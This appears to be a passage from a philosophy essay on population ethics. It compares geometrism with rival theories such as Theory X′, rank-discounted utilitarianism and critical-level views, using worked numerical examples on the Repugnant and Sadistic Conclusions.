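Geometrism gives the right answer in Parfit's own case, that ten million people suffering agony for a day less than fifty years is worse than ten people suffering it for the full fifty years. If fifty years of agony make a life worth −100 and a day less reduces the badness in proportion, then with *r* = 1.01 the ten people's hell has a value of about −957 and the ten million people's hell about −10,099. But if the smaller hell contains a thousand people, its value is −10,099.52, which is slightly worse than the larger hell's −10,099.45. The theory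 then implies that it would be better for ten million people to suffer than for a thousand to suffer one day longer.

Arrhenius, developing an idea of Krister Bykvist's, gives another example. Suppose a great many people already live in hell, and we can add many more hellish lives along with one life barely worth living. Each new hellish life joins a long list and counts for almost nothing, while the one good life is alone on its list and counts in full. With *r* = 1.01 and a thousand people already at −100, adding one person at 1 and a million more at −100 raises the value of the world by about 0.52.

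Geometrism avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, on which it can be better to add lives not worth living than to add lives worth living. Under Geometrism, adding only good lives always improves a world, and adding only bad lives always makes it worse. But that is little comfort if one mediocre life is enough to compensate for all of the million hellish lives.

### Leaving bad lives undiscounted

The obvious repair is to discount only the good lives and add up the bad ones in full. Pivato points out that rank-based theories can treat the two lists differently, and that doing so would fit the common intuition that the trillionth life of terrible suffering adds as much evil to the world as the first. The repaired theory would still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and accept every mere addition, because both results concern only the good list. It would also give the right answers about the two hells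 and about adding a million people to hell.

But the good lives in a world would still have a limited total value, while the bad lives would not. This leads to a version of Parfit's Absurd Conclusion described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A population of a million people with very good lives and one person with a bad life seems good on the whole. But if only the value of the good lives has a limit, the population eventually becomes bad as it grows in proportion, to two million and two, three million and three, and so on.

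Suppose the good lives are at 100 and the bad life is at −100, with *r* = 1.01. The table gives the value of several copies of this world taken together.

| Copies | Bad lives discounted, as in Sider's theory | Bad lives undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9,901 | 9,900 |
| 102 | 3,660 | −100 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | −89,900 |

On the repaired theory, 102 copies of a good world together make a bad one. Each copy has the same proportion of happy and unhappy people, yet even the second makes things worse, because the first million good lives have already brought the value of good lives extremely close to its limit. Spreading the copies over many centuries, which was decisive in Parfit's own version, would not help, because the theory counts everyone who ever lives as one population. Bringing *r* closer to one only raises the number of copies needed, to about a trillion when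 *r* = 1 + 10⁻¹².

The middle column shows that Sider's own theory has a related problem. As copies are added, their total value shrinks towards zero, so a thousand copies of a splendid world are worth less than a single life at 1. The total stays positive only because the bad lives are no further below zero than the good lives are above it. If the unfortunate person in each copy is at −110, one copy is worth 9,990 and 250 copies together are worth about −87.

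A compromise would be to discount bad lives more gently than good ones. If we keep *r* = 1.01 for the good list and use 1.001 for the bad list, the limit on the badness of lives at −10 rises from 1,010 to 10,010, but 475 lives at 100 still outweigh any number of them. And if we copy the world with one person at −100 and a million at 100, it becomes bad after 107 copies, compared with 102 when bad lives aren't discounted at all.

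## What rival theories give up instead

### Ng's trilemma

Replacing Sider's weights with better ones would not make geometrism egalitarian. Ng proved in 1989 that no theory can meet all of the following conditions, and Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, have since generalised his result:

- Mere addition never makes a world worse.
- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism holds, so a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total.
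- The Repugnant Conclusion is false.

The conflict appears if we take a world of splendid lives, however many, and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If mere addition never makes a world worse, the enlarged world is not worse than the original. Now consider a third world, the same size as the enlarged one, in which everyone lives at twice the level of the added people. If we added enough people, this equal world has a higher total than the enlarged one, because the added people gain more than the original people lose. By Non-Anti-Egalitarianism it is better than the enlarged world, so it is also better than the original. Since the level of the added lives can be as low as we like, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. The proof assumes that "better than" is transitive and that any two worlds can be compared.

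With *r* = 1.01, two lives at 100 have a geometric value of 199.0. Adding 998 people at 1 raises it to 298.0, so a geometrist accepts the first step. A thousand people at 1.3 have a geometric value of only 131.3, so she rejects the second step, although it raises total welfare from 1,198 to 1,300 and makes everyone equal.

### Theories that reject mere addition

Most of geometrism's rivals keep Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and give up mere addition instead. Ng himself described one, which he called Theory X′. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, writes it as

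value = average utility × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *kⁿ*⁻¹),

where *n* is the number of people and *k* is a constant between zero and one. It is a version of Hurka's view with a definite formula for the effect of population size. Ng thought that, mere addition aside, it met all of Parfit's requirements, though he preferred the total view.

In 2014 the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed rank-discounted utilitarianism. It uses geometric weights, as Sider's theory does, but puts everyone in a single list that starts with the worst-off person. If *w*₁ is the lowest utility in the world, *w*₂ the next lowest and so on, the value is

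*w*₁ + *w*₂/*r* + *w*₃/*r*² + …

Asheim and Zuber also allow a theorist to transform the utilities before weighting them. If we leave the utilities untransformed and set *k* to 1/*r*, then Theory X′, rank-discounted utilitarianism and geometrism agree on the value of every perfectly equal population. They therefore avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in the same way, and differ only over unequal populations.

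Critical-level theories, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed, subtract a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each life's utility before adding. If the critical level is 3, a life at 10 contributes 7 and a life at 1 contributes −2.

The table compares the four theories on some very small worlds, with weights that halve at each rank and a critical level of 3.

| Life utilities | Geometrism | Theory X′ | Rank-discounted | Critical level |
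|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 and 1 | 10.5 | 8.25 | 6 | 5 |
| 10, 1, 1 and 1 | 10.875 | 6.09 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 and −1 | 9 | 6.75 | 4 | 3 |

Adding a person at 1 makes the world better on geometrism and worse on the other three theories. All three also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, since they rank the world with one added life at −1 above the world with three added lives at 1. The two faults are connected because, if adding good lives can lower the value of a world, adding a single life slightly below zero may lower it less.

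Ng admitted that his theory rejects some mere additions, but thought that a *k* close to one would confine the problem to less compelling cases, where the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else or the population is already very large. Arrhenius doubts this. Suppose the only person in the world has a life at 1, which is barely worth living. With *k* = 0.99, adding someone at 0.004 makes the world worse, yet it is hard to believe that her life is *much* worse than one barely worth living. Theory X′ also shares a defect of the average view, that adding a life below zero can make the world better. With weights that halve, a world with one person at −10 has a value of −10, and adding a second person at −1 raises it to −8.25. Under rank-discounted utilitarianism with untransformed utilities, adding a life below zero always makes the world worse.

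But it sets a very high bar for adding people whose welfare is above zero. With *r* = 1.01, adding someone to a world of a thousand people at 100 makes that world worse unless her welfare is at least about 99.995. The hermit at 50, who adds a little value on geometrism, would lower the value of this world by almost 50.

### Critical levels and incomparability

Critical-level theories have one clear advantage over the other theories in the table, which is that the contribution each life makes does not depend on who else exists. The ancient Egyptians therefore cannot affect whether we should create a hermit, or which of two hermits we should create.

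Critical-level theories imply a more extreme version of the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 3, a thousand people in torment at −100 have a total value of −103,000, while 51,501 people at 1 have a value of −103,002. The second world is worse, although everyone in it has a life worth living. In general, for any population of bad lives, some population of good lives is worse, which Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion. He also shows that a larger population can be worse than a smaller one even if it is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off. For example, one person at 1 has a value of −2, while three people at 2 have a value of −3.

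The critical level is also hard to set. If it is low, enough lives just above it can outweigh any number of splendid ones. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, calls this the weak repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of 3, for example, more than 97 trillion people at 3.01 are better than ten billion at 100. If the level is high, adding people with plainly good lives makes the world worse.

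Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson responded by replacing the single critical level with a range. When two populations differ in size, one is better only if it has the higher value at every critical level in the range. Otherwise the two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 3. Adding a person with welfare 1 to a world containing one person with welfare 10 raises the value from 10 to 11 if the critical level is 0, but lowers it from 7 to 5 if the level is 3, so the two worlds are incomparable.

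This version meets all three of Ng's conditions as stated above. Mere addition never makes a world worse, because the larger world is always better at a critical level of zero. Populations of the same size are ranked by their totals, so Non-Anti-Egalitarianism holds. A drab population is never better than a splendid one if drab lives fall within the range. The theory escapes the proof by holding that some pairs of worlds can't be compared. Arrhenius finds this a questionable way out, and it leaves much undecided. The splendid population is not better than the drab one either, and adding three people at 1 is no longer better than adding one at −1.

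### Pivato's impossibility result

Rank-discounted utilitarianism favours equality at every level of welfare and still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Pivato explains why nobody can adapt geometrism to do the same. He proves that a theory cannot do both if it counts people who never exist as zeros, as geometrism does, and adds up contributions that depend on rank.

Suppose a theory ranks good lives from best-off to worst-off and multiplies the value of each by a positive weight. It cannot both favour transfers from the better-off to the worse-off and keep the value of a vast drab population below some limit. Favouring those transfers requires weights that never fall as we move down the list, but the limit requires weights with a finite sum, which must shrink towards zero.

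The conflict also arises without any weights. If non-existence counts as zero welfare, then taking welfare from an existing person to create someone new is a transfer to a worse-off person. Suppose one person has a life at 100, and we move 0.01 from her to each of 9,999 people who would otherwise never have existed. Ten thousand people then have lives at 0.01. Anyone who thinks transfers from the better-off to the worse-off never make things worse must say this is at least as good as the original, and that ten thousand people at 0.02 would be better still.

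Asheim and Zuber avoid this because they rank only people who exist. Adding someone at zero is therefore not neutral on their theory. If each weight is half the previous one, adding that person to a world with one person at 10 lowers its value from 10 to 5.

Pivato offers a partial repair for theories that treat non-existence as zero, by letting them favour equality in transfers between people who stay above some small positive threshold. In his example, the threshold is 1, and up to that point the *n*-th best life contributes its utility times ln(1 + 1/*n*²). These multipliers sum to about 1.30. Above the threshold, a life at *u* contributes ln(*u* + 1/*n*²), so an extra unit adds more value when it goes to someone further down the list. The resulting theory accepts every mere addition, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and favours equality among everyone above 1.

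Pivato admits that this is a "rather stingy version of inequality aversion," because it leaves out the worst off among those with good lives. It also makes the threshold very important. No number of people at 1 would be as good as one person at 3, yet about 48 million people at 1.1 would be better than a million at 100. This resembles the problem with a low critical level, since enough lives slightly above the threshold can outweigh any number of splendid ones.

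### Is rank-discounting egalitarian?

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that Asheim and Zuber's theory is not a plausible form of egalitarianism when the number of people varies. If *r* = 1.25, so that each weight is 0.8 times the one before, two people at 100 have a value of 180, and adding a third at 100 raises it by only 64. Everyone in each world is equally well off, so a concern for equality cannot explain why the third person counts for less. The theory also ranks one person at 100 above two at 50, again without any inequality to justify the ranking.

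Geometrism implies these verdicts too, because the two theories agree about equal populations. But the verdicts are less awkward for a geometrist, who holds that extra lives have diminishing value and does not claim to promote equality.

Kowalczyk's other cases concern unequal worlds. Suppose one person is at 1 and another at 10, and we can add either six people at 1 or one person at −1. On rank-discounted utilitarianism with the same weights, the first option has a value of 6.05 and the second 6.2. The theory therefore ranks adding the bad life higher, even though adding the six good ones would leave the world less unequal on several standard measures.

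Copying a population can also reverse the theory's rankings. A world with lives at 1 and 20 has a value of 17, and a world with lives at 2 and 18 has a value of 16.4. With four copies of each world, the values are 27.13 and 27.67, so the more equal world is now better. This happens because the worse-off half take a growing share of the total weight as the population grows. On one popular defence of the theory, we choose between worlds as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in them. Kowalczyk points out that the reversal rules out this defence, since copying a world does not change our chance of having each level of welfare.

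Geometrism has the reverse problem. With the same constant, a world with lives at 18 and 4 has a value of 21.2, so it is better than a world with lives at 20 and 1, which has a value of 20.8. With four copies of each life, the values are about 57.97 and 60.25, so the less equal world is better.

### Avoiding both conclusions

Sakamoto shows that a theory can favour equality and avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. His formula adds two parts. The first rises with total welfare but has an upper limit, and the second is the geometric mean of everyone's utility, which counts as zero if anyone's utility is zero or negative. However many lives barely worth living a population contains, the first part stays below its limit and the geometric mean is tiny, so a population of excellent lives can be better than any number of them. Adding bad lives lowers the first part and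 makes the geometric mean zero. Adding good lives is always better than this, because it raises the first part and the geometric mean is never negative.

Ng's proof implies that the theory must reject some mere additions, and it can count them as very large losses. Suppose the limit on the first part is 1. A galaxy full of people at 100 has a value of about 101, but adding one person at zero lowers the value to below 1. A single person living alone at 1 would then be better than the galaxy with the extra person. Sakamoto himself calls this kind of result unacceptable. He also proves that any theory that has a few standard features and avoids both conclusions must have a similar problem. Under any such theory, there is some happy population for which no improvement in everyone's lives could make up for adding one person at zero.

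### How close to the total view?

Anyone who rejects some mere additions must decide which ones to accept, and Spears and Stefánsson argue that this choice pushes her close to the total view. They imagine that humanity has a long and splendid future, in which most people live much better than a happy professor does today. Adding one more life like the professor's would surely not make history worse. But because that life would be far below the average, theories like Hurka's or rank-discounted utilitarianism could easily imply that it would. To avoid that result, we have to choose constants that make these theories behave almost like the total view, even for enormous populations.

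Starting from about 120 billion people in the past and a much larger number in the future, they calculate that *r* in rank-discounted utilitarianism can be at most about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹³. They then ask how many people, each with one per cent as much welfare, would be better than ten billion very well-off people. The answer is just over one trillion on the total view, about 1.13 trillion on rank-discounted utilitarianism, and about 1.30 trillion on their version of Hurka's theory. Anyone who finds the total view's answer repugnant will probably object to the rank-discounted answer too, since it requires only about 130 billion more people.

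A geometrist with the same *r* would also have to accept the 1.13 trillion figure, because her theory agrees with Asheim and Zuber's about equal populations. But the argument gives her no reason to choose that *r*, since under geometrism the professor improves the world whatever *r* is. Defenders of the other theories could avoid their conclusion by capping the value of any one person's welfare, but then large gains to people who are already very well off would eventually add almost no value.

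### Repugnance with other people around

Spears and Budolfson argue that the usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion is too narrow, because it compares two populations with nobody else in existence. Our choices always leave some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. If we include them, even the average view has repugnant results. Suppose ten people have a welfare of −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or ten thousand at 0.000001. Adding the ten good lives would bring the average to −0.5, while adding the ten thousand drab ones would bring it to about −0.01, so on the average view we should add the drab lives.

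They prove that a wide range of theories lead to such conclusions, including the total view, the average view and Theory X′. But their theorem requires that any small group's influence on the value of a world fade away as more people are added at some other welfare level, and Geometrism does not meet this condition. With *r* = 1.01, a world with one person at 100 and any very large number at 1 has a value of about 200, the same as if everyone were at 1.98. However many more people we add at 1, the equivalent level never approaches 1.

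Geometrism also avoids the wider version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose we can add either one person at 100 or any number of people at 0.01 to an existing population. Let *T* be the value of the existing good lives above 0.01, and let *a* be the number of them. With *r* = 1.01, the good lives are worth at least *T* + 100/*rᵃ* if we add the person at 100, and at most *T* + 1.01/*rᵃ* if we add the people at 0.01. The bad list is the same either way, so adding the one very good life is better, whoever else exists.

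Spears and Budolfson also define an "extended" conclusion that includes tiny benefits to people who already exist, and they correctly state that geometrism implies it. Suppose five thousand people are at 1,000 and another five thousand are at −1,000. We can add a hundred people at 100, or add a hundred at −100 and give one of the best-off people an extra 0.01. With *r* = 1.01, the second option is better, because the added people are so far down either list that they count for practically nothing.

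Spears and Budolfson conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion is no reason to reject the total view, since every theory has some repugnant implication. Their argument depends on whether the wider cases are as bad as Parfit's original, and Sakamoto doubts that adding drab lives to an existing population is always counterintuitive. The extended case is certainly bad, but it seems to show the same extreme bias towards the best-off that makes geometrism unattractive anyway. Someone could also object to the extended case without having a view on Parfit's.

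### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The remaining response to Ng's trilemma is to keep mere addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and accept what follows. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues for this with a version of the proof in which the original people also benefit:

| World | Population | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | One million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
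| Z | The same hundred million people, all at 3 | 300 million |

Everyone who exists in A prefers A+ out of self-interest, and the additional people in A+ are glad to be alive. Z is more equal than A+ and has higher total welfare. If A+ is better than A and Z is better than A+, then Z is better than A.

Those who reject mere addition will find this version harder to resist. With *r* = 1.01 or a critical level of 3, Theory X′, rank-discounted utilitarianism and critical-level utilitarianism all rank A+ below A, even though moving from A to A+ benefits every existing person and creates only lives worth living. Geometrism ranks A+ above A, at about 10,201 against 10,100, but values Z at only 303. It therefore rejects the step from A+ to Z, which Huemer considers a decisive objection.

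He then tries to explain away the intuition that Z is worse. When we compare the two worlds, we may be asking which one we would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live. We also cannot picture the difference between a million people and a billion, and we underestimate how small amounts add up. Almost nobody would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half fifty times.

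These explanations weaken the intuition, especially because we can test the premises of the proof on two or three people, where large numbers cannot mislead us. But the total view also has a worse implication than the one Huemer defends, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It says that a world with any number of people in torment can be better than a world of splendid lives, provided that enough others in the first world have lives barely worth living. The difficulty of picturing large numbers may distort our view of this case too, but here accepting the total view means accepting terrible suffering as well as drab lives.

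Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers, including Ng, Asheim and Zuber, argued in a 2021 joint statement in *Utilitas* that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate. Announcing the statement, Spears (2021) explained that they had different reasons for signing. Some think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but would not mind if it were, and others think it makes no sense. They agreed only that avoiding the conclusion "should no longer be the central goal" of research in population ethics.
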